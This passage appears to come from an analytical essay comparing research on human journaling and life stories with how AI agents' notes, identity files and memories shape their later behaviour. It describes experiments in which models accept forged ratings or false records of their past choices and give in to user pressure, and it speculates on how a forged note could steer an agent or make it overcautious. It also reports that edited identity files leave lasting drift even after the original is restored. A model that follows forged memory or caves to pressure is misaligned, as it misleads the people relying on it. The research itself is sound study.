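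Yet explicitly telling a model that it had written the code moved its average rating by only about half a point out of ten. This seems at odds with the strong effect of "your previous answer" in the moral dilemmas. One likely reason is that the models could read the whole patch and judge it on its merits, whereas the planted moral rating was a bare number, and they knew nothing else about it except its supposed author. The requests also differ, since someone asked for their own opinion has a reason to be consistent with what they said before, while a code reviewer has no need to agree with the programmer.

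A note-reading agent usually writes its notes at the end of a job, in the same conversation as the work. Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency in that setting. If the coding agent notes that "the quick tests were enough", that favourable judgement is in the text before any later session reads it, and it would influence any reader.

### Accepting a false record

Wang and Koch's models could not look up what they had actually answered. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether models notice a false claim about their choice when they can still read the true record. The test is a version of the choice-blindness experiments on people. Fifteen models each compared two replies from an AI assistant, picked the better one and gave reasons. In the next message, Wu thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger.

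Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same reply as focused and clear after the false claim.

In another condition, the models had to answer with a bare letter, without giving reasons that they could later reread. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Only four of the fifteen models got significantly worse, although Wu's summary describes a surge from near zero to over 50%. Six caught nearly every false claim with or without reasons, and one did better without them.

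Wu concludes that detection depends on matching text, not on genuine self-monitoring. For a model with fixed weights, though, checking the text is the natural way to find out what it chose. Written reasons protect some models from a false account of their choices, but they don't keep models from changing a choice under pressure. When the user described the choice correctly but pushed the model to change it, 13 of the models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. The 50 people in Wu's parallel experiment missed 91% of swaps, but they could no longer see both replies side by side.

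In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text that someone else has inserted into their turns. They chose harmless questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's turn and asked whether it had written everything in that turn. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text that was its own. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

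The model could also resist an insertion without recognising it. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming to have written the reply. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made the Claude models much better at detecting it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it, which depended instead on whether the text went against their usual preference. Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never remarked that someone had replaced part of it.

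### What marks a text as the model's own

The experiments with patches and inserted replies marked a text as the model's own by its position, while those with letters and ratings mostly used a label. Style is harder to fake than a label, which anyone can type.

Until recently, models were bad at recognising their own style. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of a set of texts, a tenth of which were their own. Always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate, but the models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When they had to name the author from a list of the ten models, they did no better than chance, and on the longer texts they named OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude models in 97.7% of their guesses.

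By late 2026 the best models could recognise the company behind a text, though rarely the exact model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 97.8%. But Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. It did better on models that had been public for longer, presumably because its training data contained more text by or about them, while a new model's training data contains little or nothing about the model itself.

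Models may still react to their own text without being able to identify it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which here means how uncertain a model is about the next word. Each of five open models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The gap was largest when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn. It was absent in models of about 2 billion weights and clear in those of about 70 billion. In a model that could be compared across training stages, the gap appeared only after developers had trained it to act as an assistant.

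A model seems to use a different process when asked outright whether someone has tampered with its reply. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and started its answer with a sentence about haggis. The model could report that it had not written that sentence. When the researchers altered its stored representation of the request to match haggis, the model mostly stopped objecting. It seems to compare the reply with what it had planned to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check a text against their earlier internal states to tell whether they intended it. An agent that opens a note a week later no longer has those states, so it cannot make this check.

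A model may recognise a style of writing as its own more than a particular author. In G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B identified its own one-sentence summaries as its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and almost never did so for human ones. But the probability was about as high for summaries written by the version of the model from before assistant training. For summaries it had written in character, the probability was 0.89 for a librarian and 0.05 for a pirate. When the model played the same character while reading, the average rose to 0.78. An agent whose identity file gives it a colourful voice might therefore fail to recognise its own notes if the harness loaded them without that file.

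Models can also use the outcome of a task as a clue to who did it. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. An agent reading about a failed job might therefore be more likely to attribute it to another agent.

### One sentence under three signatures

When "I value speed over checking" is saved as a note, its position in the conversation no longer shows who wrote it, and five words carry hardly any style. That leaves the signature, and each line of evidence leads to a slightly different prediction about its effect.

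| Evidence | Signed "you wrote this" | Signed by another agent | Forged as "you wrote this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions, Kumaran and colleagues | The agent holds on to speed even if a new client asks for care | The note has little effect | As for the genuine note |
| Moral ratings, Wang and Koch | Older models lean strongly towards speed, most newer ones much less | The lean is weaker | As for the genuine note |
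| Ratings of code, Khullar and colleagues | If the agent has the old code to review, the signature hardly changes its verdict | As for "you wrote this" | As for "you wrote this" |
| Inserted replies, Wang and colleagues | The agent accepts the note | The agent follows it if it suits its existing leaning | The agent resists only if the note goes against its leaning, usually without noticing the forgery |

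Many of these experiments used forged text, which suggests that a forged note has nearly the same effect as a genuine one. Wang and Koch planted ratings that the models had not preferred, and the false label "your previous answer" still influenced them. A false "you wrote this" would probably influence them too. If the forger used another model from the same company, even a long note might pass a check of its style.

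Estimates of how much the signature matters vary. Its effect was about 20 points in Gemma 3 12B, but only 5 points in GPT-5.4's moral ratings. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to current models, since the effect was weaker in all five newer models that Wang and Koch tested. None of these experiments used a statement about the model's character, such as "I value speed over checking." Such a statement describes the agent as well as recommending a way to act, and the agent might stick to it more closely than to a number on a scale.

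The note could still do harm if another agent had signed it. Models in the debates and persuasion tasks often changed their answers after reading other models' arguments, and the coding agent might take a colleague's note as advice. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, another model's answer had no effect, but it was a single letter with no argument.

How far the note departs from the agent's existing leaning should also matter. In a separate experiment by Wang and Koch, arguments for a position two steps away on the seven-point scale moved models considerably, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position four or more steps away. So a forger would probably do better with "I value speed over checking" than with "I never run tests". If the harness also loads the log of the earlier job, and the log shows the agent insisting on the slow tests and explaining why, most of the models in Wu's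 experiment would probably notice that the note contradicts it.

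## What does keeping a journal change in people?

The experiments on authorship all used text that a model could still read. People who keep a journal may never open it again, but many believe the writing itself changes them. Psychologists can't easily assign people to keep a diary for years, so they have mostly tested this belief with short writing tasks.

Of these tasks, only advice writing is meant to change what the writer believes. People pass on a message to someone else, and the researchers hope that the writers will come to accept it themselves. In expressive writing, people explore their thoughts and feelings about a painful event. In values affirmation, they explain why something they already care about matters to them.

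### Writing about painful events

In *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (Pennebaker and Beall, 1986), 46 healthy students wrote for 15 minutes on four evenings in a row. One group described trivial things, such as their shoes or their living room. The other groups wrote about their own traumas, describing only the facts, only their feelings, or both. One woman had taught her brother to sail, and she wrote about how he drowned on his first solo outing.

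Students who wrote about their feelings were in a worse mood immediately afterwards. The researchers then counted each student's visits to the university health centre for illness, and four months later asked how much the students had thought about what they wrote.

| Topic | Average visits in the 11 weeks before | Average visits in the 26 weeks after | Thought about the essay since (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
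| Trivial things | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| Feelings about a trauma | 0.33 | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Facts of a trauma | 0.27 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Facts and feelings | 0.54 | 0.54 | 2.70 |

The later period was more than twice as long and included the winter, so a rise in visits is unsurprising. Only the students who wrote about both facts and feelings showed no rise. But there were just 11 of them, and they made six visits in total before the experiment and six after, so one or two illnesses could have changed the result. Pennebaker and Beall called their findings promising rather than definitive. They had also told the students afterwards that writing might improve their health, which could have affected how readily they went to the doctor.

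Hundreds of trials followed, and the average effect shrank as they accumulated. A 1998 meta-analysis of 13 studies found a benefit of 0.49 standard deviations, while Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 studies found 0.15 across all kinds of health outcome (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018, *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms*). With an effect of 0.15, about 56% of the people who did the writing would be better off than the average person who did not.

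Reinhold and colleagues then combined 39 trials that measured depression in physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder. Expressive writing reduced symptoms by 0.09 standard deviations immediately after the last session. About six months later the difference was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Guo's 2023 meta-analysis of 31 trials with 4,012 people found the opposite timing. According to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, symptoms fell by 0.12 standard deviations overall, and the benefit appeared only at later follow-ups.

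Guo's result seems more likely to come from an effect so small that its timing depends on which trials the researchers include than from a slow recovery that writing starts. Only about a third of the comparisons that Reinhold and colleagues collected had measurements from straight after the writing. Single studies don't settle the matter either. In *The durability of beneficial health effects associated with expressive writing* (2009), a study of 68 first-year students, those who did expressive writing reported less severe depression after two months, but the experiment did not show a lasting benefit.

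People with post-traumatic stress disorder may gain more from writing. Nine studies in which trained therapists guided them through it found a large effect of 0.81, though the therapists' help may explain much of that. Others may gain nothing. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* describes three studies, mostly of women with rheumatoid arthritis, in which writing about emotions caused short-term upset but had no consistent psychological benefit later.

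*Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviews 51 studies in which people wrote about pleasant things, such as what they were grateful for or their best possible future self. The most consistent benefits were for wellbeing and positive feelings.

All these researchers measured health, mood or symptoms. Someone can become less depressed without changing their values, so the trials are not evidence that journals change values. Pennebaker and Beall came closest to testing this when they asked participants whether the experiment had any lasting effects. Of the 31 trauma writers who replied, seven rated the effect at 4 or more out of 7. Their comments mention peace of mind and understanding their own feelings, but none mentions caring about something new.

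### Release, exposure or explanation

Pennebaker and Beall thought that hiding a trauma strains the body and that writing about it relieves the strain. An experiment with college women who had lived through traumas makes this doubtful. Some wrote about their own trauma, others wrote about an imaginary one, and a control group wrote about trivial events. A month later, both trauma groups had made fewer visits for illness than the control group, even though the women who wrote about an imaginary trauma had not been hiding it.

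Another explanation is that the writing works as a kind of exposure therapy, in which people confront a painful memory until it upsets them less. That would count as emotional processing, and it fits the good results with post-traumatic stress disorder better than it fits the findings on imaginary traumas.

A third explanation is that writing helps by turning a painful event into a story with causes and consequences. In 1993 Pennebaker found that people who used more words such as "because" and "realize" benefited more from writing. But people who are already recovering may find it easier to explain what happened. In 2001 Smyth et al. tested the story explanation by having some students write about a trauma as a story and others as a disconnected list. Illness later restricted the story writers' activities less than those of a control group, while the list writers did no better than the control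 group.

Making sense of events is therefore the explanation with the best experimental support, although the effect it explains is small. Reinhold and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that no single theory fully accounts for the effect. Commitment plays little part, since people who describe a bereavement don't take a position they might later have to live up to.

### Writing about a value one already holds

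Values affirmation sounds closer to the question of whether journals change values. *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap* (Cohen et al., 2006) studied 119 African American and 124 European American seventh-graders at one school in the northeastern United States. Early in the autumn term, each student received a list of values, such as relationships with friends or being good at art. Half chose the values most important to them and wrote a short paragraph about why they mattered. The other half chose the values least important to them and wrote about why someone else might care about them. The task took about 15 minutes, and students did it once in the first experiment and twice in the second.

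African American students who wrote about their own values earned higher grades in that course, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. The racial gap in grades was 0.75 points, so the exercise closed about 40% of it. Among African American students, 20% of the control group earned a D or below, compared with 9% of those who wrote about their values. European American students' grades did not change. *Recursive processes in self-affirmation* (2009) reports a follow-up with three groups of students, in which the benefit to African American students averaged 0.24 grade points over two years.

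Cohen et al. argued that students who know of a stereotype about their group's intelligence worry about confirming it, and that remembering what matters to them eases the worry. They did not expect the students' values to change, and nobody compared those values before and after the exercise. Students ticked "I care about these values" as part of the exercise itself. The researchers measured grades and how often students turned fragments such as "_ACE" into words linked to the stereotype. African American students produced fewer such words after affirming their values (2.79 of a possible seven, against 3.25). The number of these words was not generally related to grades, though, so the evidence that less worry produced the better grades is indirect.

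Larger and later trials have found smaller benefits or none. Paul Hanselman and colleagues ran the exercise in the middle schools of a Wisconsin city. An early group of students there had benefited slightly, but a later group showed no clear benefit. John Protzko and Joshua Aronson used the original materials in an inner-city school and a wealthier suburban one and found no effect on grades. *A Values-Affirmation Intervention Does Not Benefit Negatively Stereotyped Immigrant Students* reports the result of a Dutch trial.

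Escobar-Soler, Berrios and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic. In *Effectiveness of Self-Affirmation Interventions in Educational Settings*, they pooled 144 studies with 36,419 students and found an average effect of 0.41. But 98 of those studies assessed psychological outcomes and only 50 assessed performance, so the average is weak evidence about grades. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. The exercise probably helps in some schools, where students feel threatened and have the support to do better, but not in many others.

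In Cohen et al.'s experiments, both groups wrote about a value, but only the treatment group wrote about their own values. This comparison is useful for thinking about agents, and it is the closest these writing studies come to measuring an authorship effect. It is imperfect because the two groups also wrote about different values.

### Advice the writer is meant to absorb

In 2002 Joshua Aronson, Carrie Fried and Catherine Good had Black and white students at Stanford University write encouraging letters telling younger pupils, who were supposedly struggling at school, that intelligence grows with effort. For comparison, some students wrote letters saying that people have different talents, and others wrote no letters. The students who had written that intelligence can grow came to believe it more strongly, and still did weeks later. The Black students among them, and to a lesser extent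 the white students, also enjoyed their studies more and got better grades.

Psychologists often call such exercises "saying-is-believing", after the experiments with Michael, although the people doing them are not adapting to a listener's known opinion. In a 2011 study, Gregory Walton and Geoffrey Cohen had 92 first-year students read that most newcomers worry about fitting in at college and that the worry fades. The students then wrote about how this matched their own experience and recorded the essay as a video speech for future students. Over the next three years, Black students' grades improved enough to halve the gap with white students, and they reported better health. Few of them credited the session with these improvements.

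Larger trials support a smaller effect:

- In 2019 David Yeager and colleagues reported that an online lesson on how abilities can grow, lasting less than an hour, raised lower-achieving pupils' grades by about 0.1 points. The trial covered some 12,000 pupils in a national sample of American schools.
- Also in 2019, Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues had nearly 2,000 pupils spend a few minutes giving study advice to younger ones. The advisers' own grades rose slightly over that school quarter.
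- In 2023 Walton and colleagues tested the lesson about fitting in on 26,911 students at 22 colleges. More of them completed their first year full-time, but only where the college gave students like them a real chance to belong.

This research comes closest to self-persuasion because Aronson's team and Yeager's team measured changes in the belief that ability can grow. But that is a belief about how people work, not a value, and a student could adopt it without caring more about learning.

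The evidence suggests that the results came from a change in how people interpreted events. Walton and Cohen surveyed students daily in the week after the session. Bad days made Black students in the control group feel that they didn't belong, but had much less effect on those who had written the speech, and this difference helped to explain the later grades. Commitment is another possible explanation, because someone who has told a child to persevere may feel bound to do the same, but it has less support. The trials had no group that only read the message, so we can't tell how much the writing added.

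### Do people ever read it again?

In the best-known of these experiments, people did not keep what they had written, so any benefit came without rereading it. Pennebaker and Beall asked students to put each evening's essay in a box by the door, and received 174 of the 184 essays. Cohen et al. had students seal their paragraphs in an envelope, which went to the researchers.

Controlled studies of people rereading their own diaries are scarce. In 2014 Ting Zhang and colleagues had students make a time capsule of ordinary details, such as a recent conversation and the songs they were listening to. Three months later the students were more curious to see it, and found it more interesting, than they had predicted. The researchers did not test whether rereading an old entry moves people back towards the views they held when they wrote it.

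Writing can also change what people remember. In 2000 Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh had people read a story about two roommates and then write a letter recommending one of them or complaining about him. When the writers later recalled the original story, they remembered more of the details that suited their letter and made mistakes in the same direction. In 2004 Marsh and Tversky asked people to record how they retold events from their own lives. People called 42% of their retellings inaccurate, and the share with some distortion rose to 61% when it included retellings they called accurate but admitted altering.

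These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which people exaggerated their description of Michael for fun and then remembered the essay about him without any slant. The letter writers had reworked a longer story in detail, which may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this. People often distort stories, and the distortion sometimes affects what they remember.

### A journal that only matters when the agent opens it

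Suppose the coding agent ends a bad week by writing two pages about a payroll run that went wrong, and the harness deletes the file. The next session will go as if the agent had never written them. Pennebaker and Beall's students also gave their pages away, but the writing had changed their brains. Those who wrote about their feelings reported thinking about their essays more over the next four months. An agent does no such thinking between sessions unless the harness runs it.

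The main findings on expressive writing therefore don't transfer. An agent has no blood pressure or visits to the doctor, and it can't keep the relief that a person may feel after writing about a painful event. Rereading might even do harm. An anxious account of the payroll failure, loaded at the start of every job, could make the agent overcautious for months, without the reflection that may help a person see the failure in proportion over that time.

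The difference between a story and a list might matter to agents, but for a different reason than in people. Smyth et al.'s result suggests that people benefit from making the connection between events, whereas in an agent the connection affects later sessions only by being in the notes. A list such as "payroll job; skipped slow tests; wrong totals" leaves the next session to work out what happened. If the agent instead writes a story in which the totals were wrong *because* the client kept changing the deadline, the next session has a cause and may act on it even if it is mistaken.

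A note such as "Careful checking matters because people depend on their wages" might be a counterpart to values affirmation. If the harness loaded it just as a client pressed for early delivery, it could remind the agent of a leaning it already had from training. That would not show that the agent feels threatened, which is central to the explanation of why affirmation works in people. One short exercise would also not be enough, because the agent would need the note in every session. Researchers could copy Cohen et al.'s design by having an agent write about either its highest-ranked or its lowest-ranked value, then loading that paragraph before an unrelated job.

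Many agent notes already contain advice. A person who writes "always run the slow tests" for a colleague may be persuaded by having written it, whereas an agent that finds the same line in its notes can simply follow it as an instruction.

The research on retelling probably transfers best to agents, and the problem could be worse for them than for people. An agent that condenses last month's notes may see only those notes, and next month it may condense the result. If each rewrite independently had a one-in-five chance of changing the framing, which is within the range mentioned earlier for older models, about half of all notes would have changed framing at least once after three rewrites. But the problem is also easier to fix in agents than in people, because a harness can keep the original log and make the agent condense that instead.

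Cohen et al. also suggested that 15 minutes of writing could matter for a whole term because a slightly better mark eases a student's worry, which makes the next good mark more likely. A similar loop could run through an agent's notes without any change to its weights. After reading "I value speed over checking", the agent might deliver the next job quickly, receive praise from the client again, and save a second note that seems to confirm the first. A later session would have reason to doubt both notes only if an outside fact, such as a failed payroll run, were recorded beside the praise.

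## Do the life stories people tell shape what they do, and can an agent have one?

An agent's notes about itself can come to confirm one another, and psychologists describe a similar loop in people. In *The Episodic Man*, Dan McAdams writes that "selves create stories, which in turn create new selves." He describes people telling stories about their lives, changing them in response to listeners' reactions, and then interpreting new events in light of the old stories.

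McAdams calls the product of this loop narrative identity, the evolving life story a person uses to give their life unity and purpose. For example, a trial lawyer's story might connect him to the shy schoolboy he once was and give him some idea of where his life is heading. This is a larger claim than the one behind the essay experiments, because a life story is supposed to hold together much of what a person values, while an essay might shift one attitude.

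### How psychologists score a life story

People build a life story by drawing general conclusions about themselves from particular events, which psychologists call autobiographical reasoning. Someone who remembers speaking up for a bullied classmate might conclude that she can't stand unfairness. According to McAdams, people acquire this skill in adolescence and early adulthood and get better at it into midlife. In old age they tend to simplify and soften their memories.

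Researchers usually collect the stories with McAdams's Life Story Interview, or a short written version, which asks for scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. Trained readers then score the text for themes such as agency, the narrator's sense of being able to affect their own life, and communion, which covers love, friendship and belonging. *Personal Narratives in Trauma-Related Disorders* notes that people often balance the two in their stories.

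Other themes concern the plot. *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk* defines a redemption sequence as a move from a bad state to a good one, and a contamination sequence as a move from good to bad or from bad to worse. Suppose two women are laid off from the same kind of office job at 30. One writes that the layoff was humiliating but pushed her into nursing, which she loves. The other writes that she was happy until the layoff and has never felt secure since. The first story contains a redemption sequence and the second a contamination sequence.

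Readers don't always agree on how to score people's stories. In *Can a Commercial Video Game Prevent Depression?*, participants wrote roughly five lines about each of three scenes. Readers gave a scene points for agency if, for example, the narrator gained control, achieved something or took responsibility. When two readers independently scored 128 sets of scenes, their agreement was 0.58 for agency and 0.67 for redemption, on a measure where 1 is perfect. With scores this noisy, researchers may miss real links between stories and lives.

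In 2020 Kate McLean and colleagues tried to bring order to the many features that researchers score. They analysed 2,565 stories by 855 people and found that the features fell into three groups:

- **Motivational and emotional themes**, such as agency, communion and how positive the story is.
- **Autobiographical reasoning**, or how much the narrator draws conclusions about themselves.
- **Structure**, such as whether a reader can follow the order of events.

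Well-being seems to be most reliably related to whether the narrator of a life story has some control and things turn out well, and less to how well organised the story is.

### Stories told before the change

The best evidence that stories influence lives comes from studies that collected the stories first. In *Living into the story* (2012), Jonathan Adler had 47 adults write a personal story and complete a measure of mental health before starting psychotherapy and after every session. Readers coded nearly 600 stories for agency and coherence. Agency rose over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. People whose stories gained more agency had larger improvements in mental health, and the gain in agency came first. That order makes it less likely that people told more confident stories because they already felt better.

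Still, the stories may not have been life stories in McAdams's sense. *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment* points out that patients were evaluating their latest therapy session. Because everyone was in therapy, the study can't show whether writing the same stories without a therapist would have helped. A session in which a patient made a workable plan could also produce both a confident story that day and a better mood a week later.

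William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy (2013) came closer to measuring conduct. They asked recovering alcoholics to describe their last drink and looked for stories in which it changed the narrator for the better. Among the newly sober, 83% of those who told such a story stayed sober until the researchers contacted them again some months later, compared with 44% of the others. The two groups had looked alike at the start.

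That is a large difference, and relapse is a more important outcome than a point on a rating scale. But someone already determined to stop drinking may be more likely to describe the last drink as a turning point, in which case the story would reflect their determination without adding to it. The same problem affects a 2006 finding that people who thought of themselves as ex-smokers a week after quitting were more likely to be abstinent six months later.

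Members of Alcoholics Anonymous regularly tell each other their recovery stories. *Sustainable recovery* surveyed 178 American members about how this helped them stay sober. Their answers included that it reminded them of their painful past, reinforced their recovery and helped others. The paper describes the storytelling as a form of self-persuasion, since speakers make the case for sobriety to themselves as well as to their listeners. But the evidence is the members' own explanations of their success, and the survey probably missed many people who also told their stories but then relapsed and left.

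Most studies measure well-being rather than conduct. *The Incremental Validity of Narrative Identity in Predicting Well-Being* (2016), a review by Adler and colleagues, concludes that knowing someone's story helps predict their well-being, both at the time and later, even when one already knows their personality traits, such as how sociable or anxious they are. The evidence is strongest for themes of motivation, emotion and meaning, and weaker for the story's structure, much as McLean and colleagues later found.

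The pattern has exceptions. In 2017 McCoy and Dunlop found that among adult children of alcoholics, those who tended to tell redemptive stories functioned worse emotionally. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* describes redemption as a favoured template for stories about hard experiences in the United States, where researchers have done most of this work. Americans who tell redemptive stories may therefore partly be telling the kind of story their listeners expect.

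### Why coming first does not make a story the cause

Researchers can't randomly give people different life stories, so they mostly measure the stories people already tell. Something else, such as a supportive family or a good therapist, could therefore produce both the hopeful story and the better life. *Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being* followed 157 adults, aged about 56 on average, who reported their well-being and wrote about their greatest challenge every year for nine years. A design like this can show whether the stories or the well-being tend to change first, but it can't rule out a third cause that affects the stories before it affects well-being.

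The measures may overlap too. Someone who writes "I finally took charge" is likely to score high for agency and may also report feeling in control on a questionnaire. Part of the link between stories and well-being may therefore come from asking people much the same thing twice.

Dishon, Oldmeadow and colleagues (2017) tested one small part of the theory in *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness*. Students chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The researchers then told all the students that they preferred Klee, whatever they had chosen. Half reflected on their choices before dividing points between other Klee and Kandinsky fans and rating how they felt about them, and the other half reflected afterwards.

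Among the 174 students in the analysis, those who had reflected first and found their choices personally meaningful felt more similar to other Klee fans and liked them more. Reflection didn't have this effect on students who found the choices meaningless, and it didn't lead either group to give Klee fans more points.

Reflecting on a choice can change how people see themselves, at least for a few minutes, but in this experiment it did not change how they treated others. The students themselves rated how meaningful the choices were, so one of the two factors was not randomly assigned. Choosing a painting is also very different from telling one's life story. Taken together, the studies suggest that a life story contains information about a person's future that their traits do not, but how much telling the story affects that future is unknown.

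### People who say they have no story

The philosopher Galen Strawson doubts that most people need a life story. "Against Narrativity" (2004) rejects both the claim that people experience their lives as a story and the claim that they ought to. Strawson calls some people Diachronic, because they feel that their present self was there in the past and will be there in the future. He calls others, including himself, Episodic. They remember their past but don't feel that their present self was there, and they don't see their life as a narrative. According to Strawson, they can still love, keep promises and live well. He also argues that constantly retelling the past takes people further from the truth about themselves, which fits Marsh and Tversky's finding that participants often admitted distorting their own anecdotes.

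The American philosopher Marya Schechtman replied that people have a narrative if they treat their past and future as bearing on the present, as they do when they pay a debt or save for old age, even if they never tell their life story or find a plot in it. Strawson presumably does these things. But her claim is much weaker than McAdams's. On her account, a person can have a narrative without the agency, redemption or turning points that psychologists score.

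McAdams partly agrees that a person can lack a life story. *The Episodic Man* portrays Donald Trump as living from one moment to the next, without the inner story that most adults develop. McAdams treats this as a rare exception, while Strawson thinks that being Episodic is quite ordinary. The usual research method can't easily settle the disagreement because it asks everyone for a story, and a person who never thinks about turning points will still write five lines about one when a psychologist asks.

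### Twenty-five agents in a desert

A language model will also produce an account of how it has changed when prompted for one, which makes the results of *MicroVerse* hard to interpret. In this simulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters competing for water on a 50-by-50 grid. A device at the centre produced about 37 units of water per turn. Each character lost at least 1, 2 or 3 units per turn, depending on the run, and died when it had none left. At 2 units each, the group needed at least 50 units per turn, more than the device produced.

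Each character started with a profile listing its values, moral limits, personality and goals. The characters ranged from Sela, a teacher searching for her lost pupils, to Vell, a soft-spoken poisoner whose one limit was "I will not kill a child." Mire, also ruthless, had no moral limits. The harness kept the original profile fixed and showed it at every turn next to a current profile that the agent could edit. Nothing in the simulated world enforced the limits, so characters could break them at any time.

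The agents wrote their own memories and scored each one for importance from 1 to 10. When the new memories' scores added up to a set threshold, the harness sent the model its most important memories, both profiles, and a question about whether "who you are now" should change. The prompt said to revise the profile only if the model's experiences had genuinely changed it, and that most reflections change nothing.

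The first study had nine runs of up to 300 turns, three at each rate of water loss. The agents added 111 moral limits, and 27 of them (24%) concerned self-deception, more than any other theme. Seraveth, a disgraced negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, who leads a cult, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power."

In one run, Hale, a water trader, revised its profile five times and by the end described itself as "capable of self-deception". It also wrote that it had been failing its limits through "*reorganization*, not through clear choice". Yet it never completed a trade. An agent can evidently give a more and more searching account of itself without achieving its goal. *MicroVerse* did not test whether a new limit predicted a change in behavior.

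The researchers list several other reasons for caution:

- They used only one model and a small number of runs, and the same 25 characters recur in every run.
- They had no control condition without assigned characters, so they can't say how much of the theme comes from the characters and how much from the model.
- The prompts never mention self-deception, but a prompt that puts an old self beside a new one and asks whether anything has changed invites a story of moral growth.
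- Dead characters can't reflect. Hale died before its first reflection in six of its nine runs.

They also found the self-deception theme by reading the added limits afterwards, without a second, independent reader. The theme may well have come from the model's training to be honest. Training would be the likelier source if the model had written the same limits without an assigned character.

A ruthless character that added limits protecting other people would seem to have a redemption story. In one run at the lowest rate of water loss, the seven ruthless characters had nine more limits at the end than at the start. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the changes by topic, the net gain in limits protecting other people was one. Mire added five limits, only one of which protected anyone else. Counting lines alone would have greatly overstated the moral improvement.

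In a second study, the researchers ran the agents for 40 turns once at each of three reflection thresholds. Five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80, and one at 150. The average turn of the first revision rose from 18.6 to 27.0 to 35.0. These results would be expected if a higher threshold simply gives agents fewer chances to reflect. Ruthless characters gained two limits protecting others at the two lower thresholds and none at the highest, but the study produced only eight revised profiles.

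A person may go years without asking who they have become, or may ask after a single phone call. In an agent of this kind, however, whoever sets the threshold largely decides how often the question comes up, so the threshold matters mostly as a design choice.

### Restoring the old self-description

If an agent rewrites its identity file badly, putting the old file back may not fully undo the effects. In the test that Tallam reports in *Layered Mutability*, it undid only about a third of the change in the agent's answers. The agent was built on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original file contained instructions to be careful and open about what it did not know, and the edited file contained instructions to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In some conditions the agent also saved memories of a user who kept asking for speed and confidence.

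The agent then gave advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to release a software fix that had been tested only briefly. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Openness about uncertainty | Match with current file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memories | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memories | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
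| Edited file, with memories | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edited file changed the agent's style immediately, without any memories. The figure of about a third comes from the score for decisive style, which rose by 5 points and was still 3.4 points above its starting level after the original file was restored. So 3.4 / 5 = 0.68 of the shift remained, and about a third was reversed. Thoroughness regained only 0.2 of the 3.2 points it had lost. As the last column shows, the agent's answers now fitted its own file poorly.

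Tallam calls this a ratchet, because a change to the file spreads into the memories and stays there after someone reverses it in the file. A simpler explanation is that the agent remembers what the user asked for. The user had told it that speed mattered more than completeness and that it should "lead with what to do", so it may give short, decisive answers for that reason, whatever its file says about its character.

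To settle this, the experiment would have needed a control agent that kept the original file throughout, saved memories of the same impatient user, and then answered the same questions. The edited description would count as having a lasting effect of its own only if the agent with the restored file answered more decisively than this control.

Tallam ran a second test with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, measuring how far the meaning of each answer moved from the answer given under the original file. About 80% of the shift remained after the original file was restored. But the memories in this test were 50 unrelated technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance, so they could not have recorded what the agent was like under the edited file.

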